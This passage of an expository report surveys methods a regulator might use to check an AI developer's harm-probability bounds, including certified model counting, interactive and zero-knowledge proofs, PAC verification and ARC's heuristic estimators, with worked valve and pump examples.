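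Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, developed certificates for these counts. They use a circuit in which the parts of an "and" share no variables, so the checker can multiply their probabilities, and the parts of an "or" can't be true together, so the checker can add them. The formula `a or b` breaks the second rule because `a` and `b` can both be true. The equivalent formula `a or (not a and b)` follows both rules, and if `a` and `b` each have probability 0.1, it gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The certificate contains the circuit and a proof, with hints like those in LRAT, that the circuit has exactly the same solutions as the original formula.

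These proofs can't use the RAT steps that SAT solvers use, because a RAT step can remove solutions as long as one remains. Over the variables `x`, `y` and `z`, the formula `x or z` has six solutions. A SAT solver can add `y or not z` as a RAT step, which leaves four. Bryant and colleagues found that CD4, an earlier system for certifying such circuits, allowed these steps, and they confirmed that a program written to deceive CD4 could use one to get a wrong circuit accepted.

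They tested their system on 180 formulas from a 2022 model-counting contest. D4, a program that produces the circuits, finished 123 within 4,000 seconds, and they produced and checked complete proofs for 111. This took a median of 12.5 times as long as D4 took. For seven more formulas, they could prove only that every solution of the circuit also solves the formula. That still gives a lower limit on the count, which is enough for $B$ because understating $B$ only loosens the bound.

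Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turned 96 of the same 180 formulas into Lean theorems stating their exact number of solutions. The largest certificate was 33.9 gigabytes. Almost all the failures happened while D4 or the proof generator was running, so producing certificates was the bottleneck. Their largest result is the number of Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. There are about $1.09 \times 10^{20}$. The proof combines 737 separate counts, whose certificates total 7.9 terabytes, and Lean took 90 hours to check it.

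Lean's kernel is too slow for this work. On a small problem about covering a 4-by-4 board with dominoes, it took 24 seconds to check a proof that compiled code checked in 16 milliseconds. Fichte and Szeider therefore use compiled code, so each theorem depends on extra axioms stating that the compiled checks succeeded. A regulator who allows only Lean's three standard axioms would have to reject these theorems. Count-catcher also doesn't support weighted counts yet, although Bryant and colleagues' verified checker does.

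Fichte and Szeider compared that verified checker with an unverified one by the same team on 91 certificates. The verified checker returned the correct count every time, while the unverified one was wrong on seven because of a fault in how it simplified fractions. Bryant and colleagues had run D4, the program whose results were being checked, thousands of times without seeing an incorrect result, so on this evidence the unverified checker was less reliable than D4.

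### Approximate counts

When an exact count takes too long, the program ApproxMC can estimate it. It adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 45 solutions remain after two constraints, the estimate is 4 × 45 = 180. ApproxMC repeats this several times and returns the median estimate.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, proved in Isabelle that the approximate count is within a chosen factor of the true count with at least a chosen probability. By default, the factor is 1.8 and the probability is 80 per cent. The certificate for a run lists the solutions that remained in each round, and a SAT proof confirms that there were no others. With the same time and memory limits as the counter, ApproxMC, the checker confirmed 1,018 of 1,202 certificates and took 4.6 times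 as long as the counter on average. They also found a bug in the solver that ApproxMC uses and a slight bias in its random bits, which no user had reported.

A regulator would have to allow for errors in both $A$ and $B$. If $A$ is too low by a factor of 1.8 and $B$ is too high by the same factor, the estimated risk is 3.24 times too low. The chance that at least one of the two counts falls outside its range could be as high as 40 per cent. Stricter settings reduce both the errors and this chance but take more computing. The regulator should also supply the random bits, because a company that chose them could try many sets and submit whichever gave the lowest estimate.

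### Bounds for probabilistic programs

Some models can't be expressed using only true-or-false variables. Statisticians can write these as *probabilistic programs*, which draw random numbers and give more weight to runs that fit the data. A program for the pump would draw a theory from the prior, simulate the test and record whether a leak follows.

*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents GuBPI, a tool that calculates upper and lower limits on the posterior. It divides the range of each random number into intervals and works out what the program could return for each combination. In the paper's hardest example, a lost pedestrian starts up to 3 kilometres from home and wanders back and forth in random steps until they arrive. The task is to infer their starting point, given that a step counter recorded a walk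 of about 1.1 kilometres.

Two standard sampling methods gave clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds that ruled out one of them. Simulation-based calibration of the faulty method was still inconclusive after 32 hours. On a simpler model with one unknown, GuBPI took 39 seconds and calibration took an hour, but with two unknowns, GuBPI took four hours and calibration took an hour and a half. The computation GuBPI needs grows exponentially with the number of random draws, so it is best suited to small models.

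Such limits are only as reliable as the software that calculates them. GuBPI took between 0.18 and 124 seconds on 18 benchmark questions. Beutner and colleagues report that on three of these, its limits contradicted those of an older tool that was also meant to give guaranteed limits. A simulation with a million samples supported GuBPI's limits.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) uses a bound very close to $(A+T)/(B+T)$. The paper's tool runs a program's loops for a limited number of rounds and treats the total probability of all unfinished runs as $T$. One example is the probability that someone who throws a die until it shows a six throws only once, given that every throw is even.

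A six on the first throw has a probability of 1/6, so $A$ = 1/6. A two or a four followed by a six has a probability of 1/18, so $B$ = 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9. Runs in which the first two throws are each a two or a four are still unfinished, and their probability is 1/9, so $T$ = 1/9. Zaiser and colleagues' formula amounts to $(A+T)/B$, which gives an impossible probability of 5/4 because it counts the unfinished runs only in the numerator. Adding $T$ to the denominator as well gives a bound of 5/6, and the correct answer is 2/3. Following the program for a third throw lowers the bound to 11/15. The two formulas differ little when $T$ is small. For the pump, with $T$ = 0.0001, both give 2.3 per cent.

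Treating all unfinished runs as if they would fit the data is wasteful, because most will eventually produce an odd number. In the die puzzle, each throw ends the game with a six one time in six and continues with a two or a four one time in three. The unfinished runs therefore contribute at most

$$\frac{1}{9} \cdot \frac{1}{6} \cdot \left(1 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{36}$$

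This reduces the bound after two throws from 5/6 to 7/9. A second method by Zaiser and colleagues searches automatically for a factor by which the remaining probability shrinks in each round. The company could use the same idea for an infinite family of unlisted theories. But not every program has such a factor, and the search becomes too slow for very large programs.

### A network proposes and a checker adds up

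Even an untrusted neural network can help with the hard part, which is finding the few theories that fit the data well. Networks such as GFlowNets are designed for this. For each proposed theory, the checker calculates the prior and likelihood itself and ignores the probability that the network gave. A poor network produces a poor list of theories, which makes $B$ small, $T$ large and the bound too loose to be useful, but a sound checker still won't accept a false bound.

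The GFlowNet that missed the corroded pipe put the risk of a spill at 8 per cent instead of 19. If the company lists only the two theories that the network found, $A$ is 0.0121 and $B$ is 0.148. But the corroded pipe's prior of 0.02 remains in the unlisted share, so without further proof the bound is (0.0121 + 0.02)/(0.148 + 0.02), or 19 per cent. This equals the correct figure here because the missing theory predicts both the late opening and the spill with certainty.

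This works only if a program can calculate the likelihoods. Nobody has a formula for the probability of a dataset given one of Scientist AI's English sentences, such as "the maintenance team has become careless". If the network supplied that probability, the checker would be adding up figures that the regulator has no reason to believe.

Even with exact likelihoods, the regulator still has to trust the prior, the theory space and the data. The prior is the easiest to manipulate. In the pump example, if the company set aside 0.05 per cent of the prior for unlisted theories instead of 5 per cent and gave the difference to a worn seal, the bound with no further proof would fall from 83 to about 6 per cent without any new evidence about the pump. Whether 5 per cent is enough for faults that nobody has thought of is a matter of judgement. If the prior gives them nothing, $T$ is zero and the checker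 will accept the figure for the listed theories. A company could also leave out a failed test, and the checker would still accept the calculation.

The regulator can limit these risks by fixing the prior before the tests and collecting the data itself. It can also replace the company's prior with its own, because the certificate lists the likelihoods separately. For example, a regulator who thinks a cracked casing is as likely as a healthy pump could give each a prior of 0.325 and leave the other priors and the limit on the unlisted theories unchanged. The bound would then rise from 2.3 to 4.4 per cent.

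## Interactive and cryptographic proofs about learning and inference

The counting certificates in the previous section can take up terabytes, and for many models nobody can produce one. Better software will help in some of these cases. But if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no format can give every true harm bound a short certificate.

### Why some true bounds have no short certificate

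A *Bayesian network* describes a system as a list of variables, such as faults, sensor readings and spills. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the few variables that directly affect it. The regulator wants to know whether the posterior probability of a spill given the real readings exceeds a threshold $q$.

*Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes a program that answers this with a single random simulation of the network. For $q$ below one half, it works as follows:

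- If the simulated readings differ from the real ones, it answers yes or no with equal probability.
- If they match and the simulation contains a spill, it answers yes.
- If they match and there is no spill, it answers yes with probability $(1-2q)/(2-2q)$.

The program answers yes more than half the time exactly when the posterior exceeds $q$. For the relief valve after one late opening, the posterior is about 8 per cent. With $q$ at 10 per cent, the program answers yes 49.84 per cent of the time, so the correct answer is no. Distinguishing 49.84 per cent from 50 per cent takes hundreds of thousands of runs. The simulation almost never matches a long record of readings, so no feasible number of runs would reveal the difference in that case.

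*PP* is the class of problems that a fast program can decide in this weak sense, however small the margin. The threshold problem is *PP-complete*, which means that it belongs to PP and a fast program can translate every other PP problem into it. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) credits the proof to Park. For example, one PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all combinations of values satisfy a formula. The translation gives each variable a probability of 1/2 of being true and adds an alarm that sounds when the formula is true. The alarm's probability of sounding is above 1/2 exactly when the answer is yes.

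Now suppose that every true harm bound had a certificate that was short and quick to check.

1. Every PP problem translates into a question about a threshold, so every correct answer to a PP problem would have a short certificate too. This covers both yes and no, because reversing the question gives another PP problem.
2. A program that could get answers to PP problems could count the solutions of a formula by asking about one threshold after another. Toda proved that such a program could quickly solve everything in the *polynomial hierarchy*. This contains questions such as "Is there a controller setting such that, for every combination of faults, the operator has a response that prevents a spill?"
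3. The certificates for all the answers that the program used would together form one short certificate for the question about the controller. The whole hierarchy would then collapse into NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short certificates.

Most complexity theorists expect that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. If it collapsed in this way, every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short certificate, which most experts doubt. The argument is about Bayesian networks in general, so it doesn't rule out short certificates in many particular cases, such as small explicit models.

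Nobody has proved the conjecture. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, and that question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The closest recent result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that small circuits of additions and multiplications can't compute the permanent, which is as hard to calculate as the number of solutions to a formula. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that ordinary programs may be more powerful than such circuits, so the result doesn't rule out a fast counting program.

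The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another hardness assumption, held that the time needed to solve 3SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, an OpenAI model refuted it in October with an algorithm that takes roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ steps. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat ordinary SAT solvers in practice. The refutation concerns the time needed to find answers, so it doesn't affect the argument about the length of certificates.

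### Asking random questions

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a written certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can't question. In an *interactive proof*, the regulator sends the company random questions and accepts a small chance of error. *State of the Art Report* (2023) cites Shamir's 1992 theorem that every problem a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof. These problems include every PP problem, and therefore checking any harm bound for a Bayesian network.

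The main tool is the *sum-check protocol*. Suppose a plant has two valves and the company claims that exactly three of the four combinations include a sticky valve. The variables $x$ and $y$ represent the valves, with 1 for sticky and 0 for sound. The polynomial $F(x,y) = x + y - xy$ equals 1 if at least one valve is sticky and 0 otherwise, so its values over the four combinations should add up to 3. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, here 101.

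1. The company sends $g_1(x) = x + 1$, which it says is $F(x,0) + F(x,1)$. The regulator confirms that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 1 + 2 = 3$.
2. The regulator picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates $g_1(5) = 6$. The company must now show that $F(5,0) + F(5,1) = 6$.
3. The company sends $g_2(y) = 5 - 4y$, which it says is $F(5,y)$. The regulator confirms that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 5 + 1 = 6$.
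4. The regulator picks another random number, say 7, and confirms that $g_2(7)$ and $F(5,7)$ are both −23.

Suppose the company falsely claims that the total is 2. It can't send $x + 1$, which gives 3, so it sends another expression that passes the first check, such as $2x$. The two expressions agree only at $x = 1$. If the regulator picks 5, the company has to justify $2 \times 5 = 10$ when the true value is 6, so it must lie again in step 3. Its second false expression can also agree with the true one at only one point, so the last check catches the lie unless the regulator picks that point. The company's chance of success is at most 2 in 101.

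In the sumcheck protocol, the chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most the number of variables times the polynomial's degree in each variable, divided by the prime modulus. With 100 variables, a low degree and a 128-bit prime, this chance is below one in $10^{30}$. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in Isabelle.

The same method works for probabilities. If each valve is sticky with probability 0.1, multiplying $F$ by $(9-8x)(9-8y)$ gives each sound valve a weight of 9 and each sticky one a weight of 1. The total becomes 19 out of 100, which matches the warning-light example. A second run can certify the weight of the combinations that lead to a spill, and the regulator then divides one total by the other.

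Interaction saves the regulator's time, but not the company's. For a plant with 100 valves, the regulator reads 100 short messages and evaluates the polynomial once, while the company has to add up $2^{99}$ terms to write down $g_1$ unless it can exploit structure in the model. *iSMC* (2026), for example, exploits structure by representing large sets of states compactly as decision diagrams. It is a model checker, a program that works out which states a system can reach, and it certifies its results interactively.

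The regulator must also be able to evaluate $F$ itself. Any Bayesian network provides the formula needed to do this, but a theory written as an English sentence doesn't.

An interactive proof also convinces only the person who asked the questions. A second regulator who reads the record can't tell whether the company knew the random numbers in advance. If the company had known that the first would be 1, the false $2x$ would have gone unnoticed. The *Fiat–Shamir* method replaces the regulator's random numbers with numbers that a cryptographic hash function computes from the company's own messages. The company can then publish the exchange as a file, but *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that soundness now depends on a computational hardness assumption.

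### Why upper limits are harder

Sum-check certifies an exact total, but for a harm bound the regulator needs only an upper limit on the weight of the harmful theories and a lower limit on the weight of all the theories that fit the data.

Listing ten combinations of faults that fit the data proves a lower limit of ten on how many there are. If there are too many to list, the regulator can use random constraints that each remove about half of the combinations, as ApproxMC does. Suppose the company claims that at least $2^{42}$ combinations fit. The regulator chooses 39 of these constraints and asks for one fitting combination that satisfies them all. If the claim is true, an average of at least 8 combinations will satisfy them, and the probability that at least one does is at least 7/8. If the true number is below $2^{36}$, the average is below 1/8, so the company can succeed with probability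 at most 1/8. Repeating the test a few times is enough to tell the two cases apart.

To support an upper limit, the company would have to report that nothing survived. No example can demonstrate this, so a dishonest company could report it falsely. The company can prove that the constraints are unsatisfiable, as the certificates for ApproxMC do, but that proof may be enormous.

In another kind of protocol, the regulator secretly draws a random member of the set, reveals a few facts about it and asks the company to identify it. The company can do so reliably only if few members match those facts, so success is evidence that the set is small. But here the regulator would need to draw a random harmful theory that fits the data, which is about as hard as the original inference problem.

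Adding up the weights of the safe theories instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. Before there are any data, all the weights add up to 1, so a lower limit on the safe weight gives an upper limit on the harmful weight. Once the theories have to fit the data, nobody knows the total, so even with a proof that the safe theories weigh at least 0.01, the harmful ones could weigh 0.0001 or 0.1.

### Verifying that a learner did nearly as well as possible

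The company might make the weaker claim that a trained network's average loss is close to the lowest that any network of the same kind could achieve. The regulator can easily measure the network's own loss on fresh labelled cases, but it can't test every other network to check that none would do much better.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff with formalizing this problem in 2021 as *PAC verification* (PAC is "probably approximately correct"). An untrusted learner helps the regulator obtain a rule whose loss is, with high probability, within a small margin of the lowest in a given class. The protocol is useful if the regulator needs fewer labelled cases than it would to learn the rule alone. The method doesn't assume any rule in the class is accurate.

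When the possible combinations of reading and outcome are few enough to list, the company can send a table of how often each one occurs. The regulator can calculate the loss of every simple rule from the table, so it only has to test whether the table is accurate. Testing a stated table takes roughly the square root of the number of samples needed to estimate one from scratch, or about a thousand times fewer for a table with a million entries. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification in general is closely related to testing whether data come from a distribution described in advance.

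Researchers have since broadened the method. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* gives protocols for several classes of true-or-false functions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Mutreja and Shafer extended the method to more general statistical algorithms, and *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) covers learning goals other than minimizing loss. None of these results provides a practical protocol for a large neural network that estimates posteriors.

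A regulator can also get help from a rival learner. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers two competing parties who each defend a different rule. If the regulator sees only random labelled cases, it can't decide between the rules until it draws a case on which they differ. If they differ on one reading in a million, it needs about three million cases for a 95 per cent chance of drawing one. If the regulator can ask for the correct label of any reading it chooses, the honest party can point to one where the rules differ. At a plant, getting that label would mean running the disputed test, which is impossible if the dispute is about a disaster.

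Even a perfect certificate of this kind is about an average over a distribution. The crude pressure network from earlier could pass, because one badly wrong answer in 10,000 barely raises the average loss.

### Models trained to prove their answers

A regulator making a single decision would prefer a proof about the specific answer that decision depends on. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a network to give an answer and then convince a separate checking program that the answer is right. People write the checking program by hand and prove that it is sound for every question and against every possible network.

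The greatest common divisor is a simple case. A network that answers 6 for the numbers 84 and 30 can also output the equation $6 = 3 \times 30 - 84$. The checker confirms the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides $3 \times 30 - 84$, which is 6, so none can exceed 6.

Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In the first, the network learns to imitate records of successful exchanges with the checker. In the second, it makes its own attempts and is rewarded when the checker accepts them. They trained a small network to calculate greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. Paper Notes' summary, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, reports that the checker accepted the best version's proofs 96 per cent of the time.

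The network's success rate is an average, so it may fail to prove its answer to the question at hand, but the checker's soundness holds for every question, so a wrong answer is very unlikely to be accepted. If a network convinces the checker on 96 per cent of questions and the checker accepts any wrong answer with probability at most 1 per cent, the network must be right on at least 95 per cent. More importantly for the regulator, it can see when an answer is unproved and refuse the action.

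This approach could work for harm bounds wherever a suitable checker exists. A company could train a network to propose a list of theories together with a proof that limits the unlisted ones, and the checker described in the previous section would accept or reject the proposal. But training can't supply a missing checker, and nobody knows how to write one for Scientist AI's English statements. Training also doesn't change how much computation some exact posteriors require.

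### Proving that a network produced an output

A much more developed technology lets the company prove that it ran a particular network. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the network's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the stated input. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond that fact.

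Many of these systems apply sum-check one layer at a time, reducing a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input. The company has already calculated every value in the forward pass, so its extra work grows with the size of the network and not with the number of theories. Functions such as exponentials don't fit sum-check's arithmetic well, so the proofs handle them with lookup tables.

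*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for three sizes of the older model GPT-2 on ordinary processors. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated costs for models with up to 13 billion parameters by timing each type of operation on a graphics processor and adding up the results.

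| Source of figures | Model | Text length (tokens) | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 16 | 104 s | Not included |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 s | Not included |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama 2, 7 billion | Not stated | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Four models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 512 | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
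| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 512 | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

The systems can't be compared directly, since the hardware differs and the last two rows leave out some operations. But the rows show that proofs for medium-sized models now take minutes, which may be acceptable for opening a valve during planned maintenance but not for an emergency. The company can shorten the wait by using more machines. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so the layers can be proved in parallel. For small models, its proofs take up about 6.9 kilobytes per layer.

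*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a check that takes much less computation. The company commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12, though the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes. This check gives weaker assurance, because a single run doesn't cover errors away from the path.

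Because of rounding, even a full proof may not apply exactly to the network in use. Liang and colleagues prove statements about a copy of the network with weights rounded to whole-number multiples of a fixed unit, and the network at the plant may use different arithmetic. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems certify a rounded calculation and guarantee nothing directly about the exact result. Their protocol accepts an output that is very close to the exact one and, with high probability, rejects one that is too far away. A dishonest company can exploit the tolerance in every check, so Das, Gupta and colleagues set the tolerances backwards from the input layer to stop small errors from hiding a large one.

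"Exact" here describes the output the network would give with unlimited precision, not the exact posterior. The company could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the network that learned the swapped valve chances outputs 0.46 per cent, but the correct figure would still be 8 per cent. The proof also takes the input as given, so it can't show that the valve test took place.

A commitment does solve one problem with outside testing, the risk that the company swaps networks afterwards. The regulator can run its calibration tests on the committed network and then require a proof that each answer at the plant came from that same network.

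### Proofs and logs of training

Proving how the company trained the network is far more expensive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex than producing one answer. Liang and colleagues collected these costs for earlier systems:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit |
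| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 102 days for a network less than a thousandth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model.

An alternative that takes less computation is to log the training and let an auditor repeat it. Hardware varies in how it rounds numbers, so an honest repeat can give a different result, and researchers have worked on making training reproducible. Liang and colleagues object that auditors need either access to private data and weights or as much computing power as the original run.

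Their own system avoids the training process and certifies its result:

1. The regulator chooses how to measure the loss and what values it will accept.
2. The company commits to its weights.
3. Only then does the regulator choose the test cases.
4. The company calculates the loss on those cases and proves that the committed network attains it.

The order prevents the company from tailoring the weights to the test, and the work required doesn't depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use. For a posterior estimator, the certificate proves an average loss on the regulator's cases, so it has the same limits as any such average.

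The safety argument for Scientist AI depends on rules about how developers train the Predictor. A full proof of training could establish that the company followed these rules on a committed dataset, which can't be determined from the answers or the loss. It wouldn't establish that the data were genuine or that training had converged. The company could also train many networks from different random starting points and submit the one it liked best, unless the regulator fixed the starting point in advance.

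### What the cryptography assumes

The interactive version of sum-check is sound against a company with unlimited computing power, because the error limit comes from counting the points where two polynomials agree. Short cryptographic proofs are usually *arguments*, which are sound only against a company that can't solve certain hard problems. Liang and colleagues use commitments that rely on the difficulty of calculating discrete logarithms. They estimate about 127 bits of security, which means the best known attacks would need around $2^{127}$ operations. A company that could calculate discrete logarithms could commit to one network and later pass off another as the committed one. A large quantum computer could calculate them, so some systems rely on hash functions instead.

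A fast, practical algorithm for NP problems would undermine both kinds of assumption, and companies could then forge these proofs. Regulators might still lack short certificates for harm bounds, because nobody knows whether counting would be easy even if P equals NP.

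## Explanations that support an estimate without proving it

A company that can't prove a bound on harm might still give a machine-readable argument for its estimate. Suppose a tank overheats only if both of its cooling pumps fail, and each pump fails on 1 day in 100. If nobody knows of any link between the pumps, a natural estimate is that both fail on 1 day in 10,000. Then an engineer points out that the pumps share a power supply, which causes about half of each pump's failures. The estimate rises to about 1 day in 200. Neither figure is proven, because there may be other links that nobody has noticed.

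In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu, all then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, proposed building a program that reasons in this way. The program, called a *heuristic estimator*, takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It always returns a number, whereas a proof checker provides no information about whether a statement is true until it receives a valid proof. The estimator treats quantities as independent until an argument links them, and revises its estimate as arguments arrive.

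### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate how many pairs lie below a million by using the fact that a number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability $1/(\ln x)^2$. Summing this over every $x$ below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

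But if $x$ is prime, that changes the chance that $x+2$ is prime. Every prime above 2 is odd, so $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. A prime $x$ above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, $x+2$ is a multiple of 3. The chance that $x+2$ is not a multiple of 3 is therefore one half, compared with two thirds for an ordinary number, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Each larger prime contributes a smaller correction.

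| Arguments so far | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Division by 2 | 12,490 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| Division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,540 |
| Division by every prime | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is 1 per cent too high. Proving results about twin primes is far harder. People and AI systems were still competing for records in September 2026, as Mackenzie (2026) reported in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*.

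The same method can also fail completely. It predicts about 6,250 pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even. The only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the estimator's probabilities account for bad luck but not for an overlooked argument. Likewise, the pump estimate of 1 in 10,000 does not account for a power supply that nobody mentioned.

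### Rules for an estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Two of them, on irrelevant arguments and on independence, are still informal.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of $aX + bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$ |
| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that $X \geq 0$, the estimate stays at or above 0, whatever other arguments arrive |
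| Irrelevant arguments | They change nothing |
| Repetition and order | They change nothing |
| Independence | The estimate of $XY$ is the product of the two estimates, unless an argument links $X$ and $Y$ |

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, *cumulant propagation*, has all of them except respect for proofs. It works through a calculation step by step, tracking averages, variances and correlations, and assumes that any correlation it isn't tracking is zero.

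This can produce impossible results. Take three gauges whose readings $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, as is that of $Y$ and $Z$, but nobody has calculated the one between $X$ and $Z$. Then

$$E[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = -1.2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$$

Setting the missing covariance to zero gives an estimate of −1.2 for a square, which can't be negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero would break linearity. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42, but the researchers knew of no fast way to extend this fix to more complicated correlations.

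An estimator also can't be expected to notice every relationship on its own, so someone has to supply the arguments. The probability that a circuit outputs 1 is the average of its probabilities with the first input fixed at 0 and with it fixed at 1. If an estimator always obeyed this rule unprompted, we could apply the rule to each input in turn and show that every estimate must be exactly right. A fast estimator of this kind would solve counting problems that most experts consider intractable.

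*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If the twin-prime arguments imply that an estimate is 500 too low, the estimator should already have added the 500.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic arguments are useful only if they exist for the facts that matter. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* formulates the hope that they do as a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which rearrange the possible inputs so that no two give the same output.

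A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of having none would be about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have none because of how they are built. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

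The conjecture covers circuits with $3n$ bits and strings of $n$ zeros. It states that a fast verifier exists with two properties:

- For every circuit with no such case, some short explanation makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no explanation does.

"Short" and "fast" mean that the length and running time grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit. If the verifier had to reject every circuit that has such a case, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts doubt. Allowing some mistakes makes the conjecture more plausible. ARC's Eric Neyman reports that, in experiments, the small circuits with the property had obvious structure that explained it. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

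Even if the conjecture is true, the verifier could accept an unsafe circuit. Suppose the 30-bit circuit leaves its first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other twenty with no visible pattern. Only 1,024 combinations of those twenty bits end in ten zeros, so the chance of no bad case is about 37 per cent. The verifier has to accept the circuits that have no bad case by luck, and the only available explanation for them is that the first ten bits don't matter. That explanation is also true of the other 63 per cent, so the verifier would accept it for them too. If an output ending in ten zeros opened the relief valve on a full tank, a regulator could receive an accepted explanation for a circuit that opens the valve.

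### Estimating rare failures

Such arguments could help most with very small probabilities. Distinguishing a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ by random testing would take about $2^{256}$ tests, but an argument about how the circuit works might do it quickly.

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example in which each number up to $2^{30}$ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 1,000 of these numbers have a total score of 40. A sampler would estimate the average over all the numbers as 0.04. The mechanistic estimator assumes that the others average zero and reports $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. That assumption can be wrong, but it is a good one here because the Riemann hypothesis implies that the total stays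 close to zero. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians have now proved the hypothesis with AI.

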